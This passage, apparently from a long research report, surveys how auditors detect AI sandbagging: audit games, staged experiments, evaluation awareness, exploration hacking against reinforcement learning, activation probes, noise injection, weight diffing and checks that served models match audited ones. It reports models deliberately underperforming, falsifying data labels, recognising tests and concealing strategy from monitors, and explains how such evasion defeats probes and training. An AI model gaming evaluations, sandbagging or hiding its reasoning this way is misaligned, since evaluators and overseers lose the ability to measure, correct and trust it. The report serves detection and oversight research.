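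Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the auditor reach the right conclusion. Sometimes the evidence was misleading. One tool altered the suspect's activations to make it more honest, but the tool often caused false confessions, which the auditor then pursued, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the auditor misread good evidence. When the auditor received summaries of a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, it concluded that the model was flattering the user.

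The white-box tools helped with some models, but never as much as the best black-box tools. This is compatible with the failure of black-box methods in the sandbagging game, because none of the 14 behaviours was sandbagging. Many of them, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers once an auditor asks about the right subject. Sandbagging is harder to spot because a good sandbagger's wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. The auditor also could not fine-tune the models, and fine-tuning was the most useful form of access in the sandbagging game.

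The suspect model's training also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51% of the time against models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22% of the time against models trained on examples and given the stricter training, and no tool added more than about 2 points.

Every model in this benchmark was hiding something, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated auditor on an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that nothing was hidden. It usually reported a vague aim that the model had made up, such as keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, the auditor was correct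 roughly half the time.

### How much the games can prove

The sandbagging game had one team of auditors and ten models, counting the trial, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate how often auditors would miss a sandbagger or accuse an innocent model. Flipping a coin for each of the five final models would give one or no right answers 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. The results are therefore compatible with guessing, and do not show that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing.

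The results also don't cleanly measure how much training access helps, because the auditors began the second phase with their conclusions from the first and everything they had learned in 160 hours. The findings about particular methods, such as the failure of careful reading against Cedar, are more reliable because researchers could examine them after the game, when they had the passwords.

Measuring error rates takes many more audits. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 audits by 25 people. They audited research projects, some of which an expert had deliberately steered to a false conclusion, so the game tested for sabotage rather than sandbagging. The auditors had the code, the results, a log of the work and help from AI models. Yet in pairs of one sabotaged and one honest project, auditors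 were more suspicious of the sabotaged one only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At one cutoff, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones.

False alarms matter more when real cases are rare. With error rates like these, if 1% of projects were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would actually have been sabotaged. A regulator who treated every suspicious score as sandbagging could face the same problem. The study also suggests that better auditors may not need better access. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the individual acts of sabotage without being able to run experiments, while the human auditors, who could run them, fully identified 17%.

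### A game that asks where the sandbagging came from

No audit game has yet required auditors to determine whether the developer or the model was responsible for a low score. In the sandbagging game, the red team was always responsible, so there was only one possible answer.

An audit game about the origin of low scores would need some that a pretend developer arranged, some that a model chose, some caused by accidents such as poor training data, and some that accurately reflected the model's ability. It would also need a pretend company with training data, checkpoints, staff messages and people to interview. In some rounds the company should be able to delete or forge its records, because otherwise the game would only measure how well auditors do when the company cooperates.

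Different teams should then examine the same case with different levels of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar design for simpler audits, such as testing whether a developer reported a model's real response. It varies how much of the model auditors can see, how many questions they can ask and how much computing power they have. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) suggests what to expect from teams with the least access. In its example of an investigation after an incident, a regulator with black-box access can show that a system behaves harmfully but cannot tell whether the model or its input is the cause.

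The organisers could test the blinding by presenting the same weights twice with different company histories. Auditors who see only the weights should do no better than chance at telling the two cases apart. If they did better, the organisers would have accidentally revealed some clue.

The scoring should reward honest uncertainty. The fixed cutoffs in the sandbagging game gave the auditors a reason to exaggerate, and Taylor and colleagues think they probably did. One alternative is the Brier score,

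$$B = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the auditor gives to origin $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the true origin and 0 for the others. Lower is better. On two cases with identical weights, one caused by the developer and one by the model, an auditor who gave each origin 50% would score 0.5 both times. One who confidently blamed the developer twice would score 0 and then 2, which is worse on average.

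About 96 independent cases would be enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Human teams could hardly examine that many, so AI auditors would probably have to examine most of them.

Cases in which the sandbagging originates with the model would be the hardest to construct, because a red team that trains a model to fail has already chosen the strategy. The red team could instead train the model on documents that give it a reason to score low, without any examples of failing, and see whether it starts to fail. Taylor and colleagues suggest using such documents for future model organisms. But people would still have supplied the reason, as WordMill did by accident with Mill-3, and the referee would need a rule for deciding when the choice to sandbag counts as the model's own.

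## Experiments in which the model has its own reason to fail

The red team in the AI Security Institute's game decided when Cedar and Oak would fail, so neither model needed its own reason to fail. Other researchers have given a model a reason to score low without telling it to do so. They usually ask the model the same questions in two runs, but only one run includes information that a high score will have a consequence the model might try to avoid. Because the questions and weights are the same in both runs, a large drop in accuracy probably comes from that information.

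### Apollo's arithmetic test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran an early experiment of this kind in December 2024, using arithmetic questions. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, Apollo told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without this information, and its chain of thought explicitly mentioned the need to underperform. The test was one of a set that led Apollo to report that five leading models of the time were capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

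Without being told to give wrong answers, the model had to infer that it could do no research unless its developer deployed it, and that getting some sums wrong would therefore serve its goal. This test is closer to model-initiated sandbagging than van der Weij and colleagues' experiments with instructed models. But Apollo supplied both the goal and the threshold, much as WordMill's documents did for Mill-3. Although the experiment is good evidence that a model could devise and carry out the strategy, it is weak evidence that a model would have such a goal without being given one. The experiment in which Tice and colleagues showed Mistral Large a developer's note has the same limitation.

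### Following a prompt or pursuing an aim

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that researchers were reading too much into results like these. It compared the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be producing language until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing Nim. A prompt that mentions a goal, a threshold and a penalty may cue a language model similarly.

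The objection applies most directly to experiments that instruct a model to fail, which may show only that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible". Apollo's test is harder to classify because the prompt contained two conflicting considerations. Whether a model that acts on the second is scheming or obeying depends on how it weighs them, and Summerfield and colleagues complain that nobody has set out a theory of this. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also given information that another is better. It may waver between the two, and nobody would find that alarming. They also compare models to actors, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how they behave off stage.

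They want control conditions, measurements of how often a behavior occurs instead of striking excerpts, and more caution with words like "pretend" and "know". They do not claim that scheming is impossible.

One possible reply is that a low score misleads the evaluator even if the model is only playing a part. If a model fails a test on biological weapons because it is acting out a story about a machine that wants to survive, its knowledge of biological weapons is still there. This reply seems right about safety, but it leaves open how often a model would fail without a cue. An investigator needs that frequency to judge whether the model was the source of a particular low score.

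A better set of controls could help. Suppose a model's accuracy is $a_0$ with no note about consequences and $a_c$ with a note that a score above 50% will block its deployment. Let $a_n$ be its accuracy with a note that mentions the same threshold but gives it a trivial consequence, such as which folder the results go into. The total drop then has two parts:

$$a_0 - a_c = (a_0 - a_n) + (a_n - a_c).$$

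If the whole drop is in the first part, the model was treating the number as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. If most of it is in the second, the consequence mattered, although the model could still be acting out a familiar story. A model that is really trying to secure its deployment, rather than just following its prompt, should also underperform under different wording, without an assigned goal, and when the relevant facts come from a document it happens to read.

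An evaluator making these comparisons needs about 290 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. A few transcripts in which the model writes about failing on purpose can show that the behaviour occurs, but not what caused it.

### Taking the hints away

*Exploration Hacking* reports an audit of frontier models that partly answers the criticism. The models answered questions from WMDP and from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The fullest prompt told them that they were in reinforcement learning, encouraged them to think strategically and gave them a strategy for underperforming. The sparsest told them only that they were in training. In the scenario, a model that showed high capability would face shutdown or retraining, which gave it a self-preservation motive to underperform. A judge model then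 read each chain of thought and classified the response.

Compared with a prompt that did not mention training, the most detailed prompt lowered accuracy by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the least detailed prompt, most models answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing dangerous information, and they rarely reasoned about protecting their weights from change. Much of the underperformance in staged experiments therefore seems to come from the staging, as Summerfield and colleagues argue.

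The knowingly wrong answers are harder to dismiss, because nobody asked for them and they would lower a score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The apparent motive was to prevent harm, so whether they count as strategic depends on whether preventing harm is a benefit from the model's point of view. Their origin is also mixed, since developers train models to be reluctant to help with weapons but generally want an open refusal rather than a wrong answer.

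A second version of the audit put the information in files that the models could find while they worked. Twelve models took the virology test 20 times at each level of information. The judge classified 56 of 240 trials (23.3%) as exploration hacking with the fullest files, 45 (18.8%) with fewer and 43 (17.9%) with the fewest, a decline that could be due to chance. The audit's overall conclusion is that current models do not resist training spontaneously. The experiments with prompts support this better than those with files, although even the sparsest files gave the models information about their training that an ordinary test might not contain. In many trials, a model reasoned about its situation and then answered as well as it could.

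### What developers and testers report for 2026 models

Developers also look for sandbagging in ordinary test runs, where the model has not been given a reason to fail. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an audit of 800 randomly chosen transcripts, 500 from automated tests on chemical and biological weapons and 300 from hacking tests. A grader model scored none of them above 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. One transcript stood out as strange, but only because the model's answer had turned into gibberish.

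If the transcripts were independent and the grader never missed a case, finding none in 800 would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the grader may well have missed some, because it could catch only sandbagging that was visible in the text, and Cedar's errors had looked genuine even to people searching for sandbagging. The transcripts on chemical and biological weapons also came from a version of the model without safeguards, since the ordinary version tends to refuse such questions. The version without safeguards may have less reason to sandbag.

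Models have sometimes underperformed without revealing it in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this when instructed to, even against monitors built to detect sandbagging. This is little evidence of whether Astra would sandbag without being asked, but it makes a lack of incriminating reasoning less reassuring. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, quotes OpenAI's assessment that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

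Astra can also control its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of medium length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Monitoring only a model's actions is no substitute for monitoring its reasoning, because a deliberate failure and an unintentional one can consist of the same actions.

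Apollo tested whether explaining the stakes changed how often Astra falsified data. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. The experiment measured falsified work rather than low test scores, but the same comparison would work on a capability evaluation.

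A threat to the model itself seems to have mattered less in a UK study. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. Some tasks involved training a model, either the assistant itself or a different one, to be less protective of its own existence. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, but they did so openly, usually because of the purpose of the research. Removing the threat to the assistant did not change the overall refusal rate.

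### Evaluation awareness

A model can hold back on tests and perform normally elsewhere only if it can tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They measure it by counting how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test, or by asking it whether a given conversation came from a test.

Souly and colleagues used both methods. Their simulation copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, while another model played the user and made up the tools' outputs. The table shows how often two of the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

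| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include passing mentions, and the models often carried on afterwards as if the work were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its full reasoning, so it may still have suspected one.

For the second method, the researchers showed a model two transcripts, one from a real coding session at the institute and one from a simulation of similar work. The most accurate model, Opus 4.5 Preview, picked out the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models picked out the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the situation was so sensitive. Better engineering can make an environment look more realistic, but it can't hide the fact that a model would rarely be given the task in normal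 use. Many dangerous-capability evaluations probably have this problem, because they test tasks that customers rarely request, such as a model copying its own weights off a server.

Newer models more often express suspicion that they are being tested. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo used different scenarios from the institute, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to express such awareness. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that the frequent suspicions of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 make their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Apollo similarly said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial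 evidence about whether it was aligned.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" only for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test. It identifies these cases from the chain of thought, but acknowledges that this cannot establish cause. Models also raise the possibility of a test during real work. In OpenAI's records of its employees' coding sessions, 0.76% of the model's work contained such reasoning.

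Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests much less often. In some cases it also misbehaved more, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. The experiment measured behaviour rather than ability. An equivalent experiment for sandbagging would suppress the same patterns during a capability evaluation and check whether the score rises.

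A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic decoded the activations of an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation with a distressed user. The decoded text described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation, including the model's answers, had mentioned grading.

### Holding out against reinforcement learning

An evaluator who suspects a model of holding back can use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing well. Exploration hacking, in which the model avoids trying good answers, could defeat this. The reason is easiest to see in GRPO, a common training method in which the model attempts each problem several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal for that attempt is its advantage,

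$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes attempts that earn more than the average reward more likely and those that earn less than it less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the rewards. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. With a 20% chance of success on each attempt, 97% of problems will produce at least one success to reinforce. If the model holds its chance of success down to 0.01%, only about one problem in 625 will.

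*Exploration Hacking* breaks the strategy into five requirements. The model must recognise that it is in training, be inclined to reason strategically about this, work out a strategy that would succeed, act on it consistently, and keep doing so while training works against it. The audit of frontier models covered the second, third and fourth requirements, and found that models mainly fell short on the fourth, acting on the strategy. The researchers built model organisms from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to study the fifth.

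On the coding benchmark KernelBench, a model that researchers had only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while one they had trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500. Whether underperformance persisted also depended on the model's strategy. On multiple-choice biology questions, the score of a model trained to give any wrong answer rose from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50%. Another model followed a fixed rule that ignored the content of the question, and its score did not change, even though it came to follow the rule less reliably.

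Other organisms underperformed only when there were signs of a test. One wrote faulty code if the task imported Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. It passed about 65% of test cases without the import and about 20% with it, and the most thoroughly trained version's pass rate stayed low throughout reinforcement learning. Another answered biology questions using a search tool, but when an evaluation tag was present, it searched for vague phrases such as "biology studies" instead of the virus in question. Reinforcement learning improved its answers when the tag was absent and made them worse when it was present, although the training rewarded accuracy in both cases.

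These results make reinforcement learning look less dependable than it did in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, where it usually recovered a skill as long as the locked model made real attempts. But the model organisms were trained to resist, so they show what a resistant model could do, not that a model would learn to resist without such training. A developer could build a resistant model in the same way.

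The organisms were also fairly easy to detect. Monitors could tell them apart from smaller, honest models with similar scores, even from the final answers alone, and adding noise to the weights temporarily raised their scores. These organisms wrote openly about their strategy in their chains of thought, so ones that hid it better might be harder to detect. They had more trouble resisting training on tasks that give partial credit, because attempts that all fall short can still earn different rewards. Fine-tuning on good examples also overcame the resistance. The coding organism regained full performance after about 100 steps of fine-tuning on quality-filtered examples from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

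### Whether a developer-trained model would show the same signs

A score that changes with the stated stakes is weak evidence that the model initiated the sandbagging. A simple password lock like Cedar's should produce the same low score whatever the prompt says about deployment. But a developer could train a model to fail whenever the prompt mentions a safety threshold, and that model would also appear to respond to the stakes. A score that stays the same does not rule out model-initiated sandbagging, because a model with a settled reluctance to engage with dangerous subjects may hold back whether or not anything depends on the score.

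A developer can also train a model to state an intent to underperform, as with the coding organism. The researchers instructed a larger model to reason about whether a safety team was testing it and to underperform if so. They then removed the instruction from the transcripts and trained Qwen3-14B on them. The trained model wrote the same kind of reasoning in its private chain of thought, as if the plan were its own.

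Signs that the model recognised a test are even less useful for distinguishing the two kinds of sandbagging, because a developer who wants a model to fail only on evaluations has to give it some way to recognise them. The coding organism's trigger was a line that appears naturally in many safety tests. Recognition is also common in models that show no sign of sandbagging, so treating it as evidence of sandbagging would cast suspicion on most current frontier models.

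Asking the same question formally and casually can reveal a hidden ability. An evaluator might put a virology question in an exam format, then ask for the same fact while the model is helping a student revise. Honest models also do better in some formats than others, so the evaluator needs harmless questions of similar difficulty for comparison. If $c$ is accuracy in casual use and $f$ is accuracy in the formal test, the figure of interest is

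$$(c_{\text{dangerous}} - f_{\text{dangerous}}) - (c_{\text{harmless}} - f_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Suppose a model scores 75% on dangerous questions when asked casually and 45% when asked formally, while its scores on harmless questions are 80% and 74%. The drop is 30 percentage points on the dangerous questions and 6 on the harmless ones, and the excess gap of 24 points is hard to explain by format alone. A developer's lock that responded to signs of a test would leave the same gap, but one that required a password would leave none, since the model would fail in both settings without it.

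## What weights and internal activations show

A model's answers may not be enough to determine whether a developer's lock or the model's own choice caused a low score, so an auditor can also examine its weights and activations. One set of either reveals little by itself, so the auditor learns more by comparing the final model with an earlier version, its activations on a test with those in other settings, or the audited model with the one the public uses.

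### A model and its earlier versions

The simplest calculation subtracts the earlier weights from the final ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{final}} - W_{\text{earlier}}.$$

The difference in weights shows which layers changed and by how much, and it can also show something about how they changed. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and merging it into the weights. For each layer, the difference is then the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, so its rank (the number of independent patterns in it) is at most a small number the developer chose, such as 16. Training all the weights normally produces a much higher rank. A low-rank difference is therefore good evidence of a separate fine-tuning step, but developers use adapters for many harmless purposes, and the weights do not show what this one was for.

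Activations can reveal more about the purpose. The auditor runs both versions on the same texts and averages the difference. For $N$ texts $x_i$, with $h$ for the activations at one layer and one position in the text,

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_{\text{final}}(x_i) - h_{\text{earlier}}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this using only the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They translated the average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the model's activations while the model was writing, which exaggerates the effects of the fine-tuning. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. When asked for a joke about a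 barista and a quantum physicist with the difference added, it wrote about "cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which had learned such things as false facts, bad advice or a secret word. An AI investigator that had the activation differences and could send five prompts identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator without the differences did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover: the investigator with the differences earned a high grade for its descriptions on 30% of the models, and the one without them on 1%.

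An auditor may not have the checkpoint from just before the suspicious step. For five false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues instead compared the final model with the original base model, from before its developer trained it to chat. The investigator did about as well as with the later checkpoint, so even a fairly old one can be useful.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model does slightly better in training if its activations always encode that theme. When the researchers replaced this part of the activations with values from each model's earlier version, three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

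A dataset that teaches a model to fail virology questions would have virology as its theme. Suppose the difference between two late checkpoints concerns virology, and the virology score falls between them while other skills hardly change. This suggests a deliberate training step, because broad training would be unlikely to single out one tested skill. The step could still have an innocent purpose, such as an attempt at unlearning.

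A disposition to sandbag that developed during long, broad training might leave no readable trace. Minder and colleagues found that chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none. Finding no trace is therefore consistent with model-initiated sandbagging, but also with an honest model or a developer who used a hidden instruction without changing the weights.

None of the 33 models was a sandbagger, and sandbaggers can be trained on narrower or broader data. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, Taylor and colleagues taught Oak to fail using only made-up hacking tasks, but trained Cedar on maths problems, everyday conversations and web pages. Oak's training would probably leave the clearer trace, but the auditors could not check because the rules barred them from comparing the models with the originals. The innocent models also had odd habits, partly so that the auditors could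 not win just by detecting fine-tuning.

A developer who expected this kind of audit could weaken the evidence by making the change less narrow or less sudden. Minder and colleagues greatly weakened the traces in their models by mixing unrelated text into the training data, though this sometimes also weakened what the training was meant to teach. They recommend the mixing to make model organisms more realistic.

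### Activations on tested and untested material

Without an earlier version, an auditor can still look for signs of deception in the activations while the model takes a test. The usual tool is a probe, which turns the activations $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers sets $w$ and $b$. A score near 1 means the activations resemble those of the deceptive examples. The auditor compares scores on the suspicious test with scores on material where the model has no apparent reason to underperform.

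Early results were very good. According to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal et al., 2026), *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on evaluations that included sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

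Later work suggests that probes may depend on what the model writes. Soopal and colleagues also report that, in a 2025 study by Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, the AUROC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on model organisms that never stated their intent in text. A probe that works only when the model writes about its plan adds little to reading the chain of thought, and would probably miss careful sandbagging, whether developer-induced or model-initiated.

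A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes to detect when an AI agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. An auditor who used the 2% threshold and flagged every session with at least one turn above it would still falsely flag about a third of harmless 20-turn sessions, assuming the turns were independent.

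In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes gave the auditors some of their best evidence, which the auditors mostly ignored. They had told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and analysis after the game showed that they were higher without its password than with it, even after accounting for which answers were right. But the auditors could not be sure what the probes were measuring, and they concluded that Cedar was not sandbagging.

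Their caution was reasonable, because the probes failed on other models. Oak and the non-sandbagging Baobab used double negatives, which triggered many false alarms. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was given its password. Maple, also non-sandbagging, looked suspicious when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when compared with a larger and more varied set.

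Comparison material is generally hard to choose. It should resemble the test, so that subject and format do not explain the difference in scores. But the more closely it resembles the test, the more likely the model is to hold back on it too, which would hide the difference.

Soopal and colleagues tested whether probes detect sandbagging or merely fine-tuning. They trained adapters that made small models, mainly Qwen 2.5-3B, fail maths word problems when the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. In an early version, the marker cut Qwen's accuracy from 54% to 2%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. A probe trained to distinguish this model from the original also perfectly distinguished a retrained version from the original.

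The researchers then trained harmless adapters, some on the same prompts but with every answer correct. The same kind of probe flagged 99.0% of examples from one harmless adapter and 99.5% from another. The probe had learned to detect fine-tuning, and nearly every commercial model is fine-tuned.

A fairer method trains the probe to distinguish a sandbagging adapter from a harmless one made in the same way. The probe worked almost perfectly on the pair of adapters used to train it, but not on new ones. Soopal and colleagues made five pairs from separate training runs, trained a probe on four, and tested it on the fifth. A pass required an AUROC of at least 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They had decided in advance to require passes on 4 of the 5 pairs, but the method passed on only 1. Using three kinds of harmless adapter raised the number of passes to 2 of 5. One of the five runs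 had not produced a working sandbagger, which can explain at most one of the failures.

These were small models, mostly one version of Qwen in compressed form, and they failed at only one subject, so probes might transfer better between runs of a frontier model. But an auditor of a frontier model usually has no matched harmless version, and would have to rely on the kind of probe that flagged nearly everything. The team also tried four probes on another harmless adapter, which responded to the audit marker only by changing format, and two of them flagged that response. So a difference in activations between tested and untested material may mean only that the model recognises the test. Detectors that read only answers can also fail. One worked well until the same team revised the sandbagging model in response to its verdicts.

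Even an accurate probe would say little about origin, since Cedar's scores were high although the red team had chosen its strategy.

### Disturbing the weights

Noise injection also compares a model with itself, this time before and after random changes to its weights. Tice and colleagues added an independent random number to each weight they disturbed,

$$W' = W + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

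and increased $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps, with five random draws at each. In theory, only a sandbagger's score should rise before it falls.

A simple classifier given only the size of the improvement distinguished sandbagging from honest models with 96.2% accuracy, on models left out of its training. As the theory predicts, noise never improved the scores of the two password-locked models when they had their passwords. However, when Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar, its best score rose by about a quarter on two tests, but the score of the unlocked Cedar often rose by nearly as much. The method might be detecting ordinary under-elicitation as well as sandbagging.

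Even a large rise in score after adding noise to a model's weights would not show whether the developer or the model was responsible for the low score, because Tice and colleagues found that noise raised scores whether they had instructed a model to fail, locked it with a password or only shown it a reason to fail. They did not know whether the method would work on sandbagging that arises during a model's main training. If it did, scores would probably rise in much the same way.

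### The audited model and the public one

An evaluator also needs to know that the audited model is the one being sold. If both are available as files, comparing their cryptographic hashes shows whether they are identical. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight produces a completely different number, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same number. An evaluator can record the hash during the audit and ask for it again after release.

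A match proves that the files are the same, but it does not cover the system prompt or the serving software, or prove that the public service runs that file. Proving that takes special hardware or a cryptographic proof for each answer, and cryptographic proofs are slow. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 41-minute proof for one prediction by a small image model. A mismatch may mean very little. Developers often compress weights to save money, which changes the fingerprint, and Soopal and colleagues got identical files from repeated training only when they used the same machine.

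If the evaluator can only send prompts, statistical tests can compare the answers. Gao and colleagues collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both services. They measured the similarity $k(y,y')$ of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they had the same token or character. With $P$ and $Q$ for the services' distributions of answers, the test estimates

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

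If both services run the same model, answers from different services should be as similar as answers from the same service, so $D$ should be close to zero. The table shows how often the test detected various differences at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Difference between the services | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Compressed weights, or a hidden watermark in the text | 77.4% (median) |
| One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | over 50% |
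| Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Pairs of different models that were not both Llamas | 100% |

A developer who wanted a low score might well submit a smaller model from the same family, which is harder to detect than an unrelated one. Running the test twice on fresh answers would raise a detection rate of 75% to about 94%, if the runs were independent, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 10%. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, which is cheap enough to repeat.

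Fine-tuning on computer code also changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, by enough for the test to detect. Fine-tuning a model to fail on virology might therefore change its answers to harmless prompts too, and an evaluator could look for that change without asking anything dangerous.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for a provider to notice because it sends ordinary prompts, each only once. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers from a trusted local copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are to that copy. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. The test detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them, and reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model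 to ignore its safety rules. It mostly missed copies with weights compressed to 8 bits. The researchers had not tried it against a provider who knew how it worked.

The test needs an authentic copy of the weights, which outsiders lack for most frontier models. Comparing answers from two services avoids this problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to compare resellers' versions of closed models with the official services, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official service's. The paper also cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts used.

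A provider can exploit this gap. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated a provider that used compressed weights for some answers and the correct model for the rest. When the compressed weights produced only 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the correct model.

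Random replacement would be less useful for sandbagging, because replacing a few answers barely lowers the score. If the real model gets 80% of questions right and the weaker one 30%, replacing a fifth of the answers gives 70%. A developer could do better by using the weaker model only on dangerous subjects. Harmless prompts would then show no difference, so the evaluator would have to compare answers to dangerous questions, which the public version may refuse.

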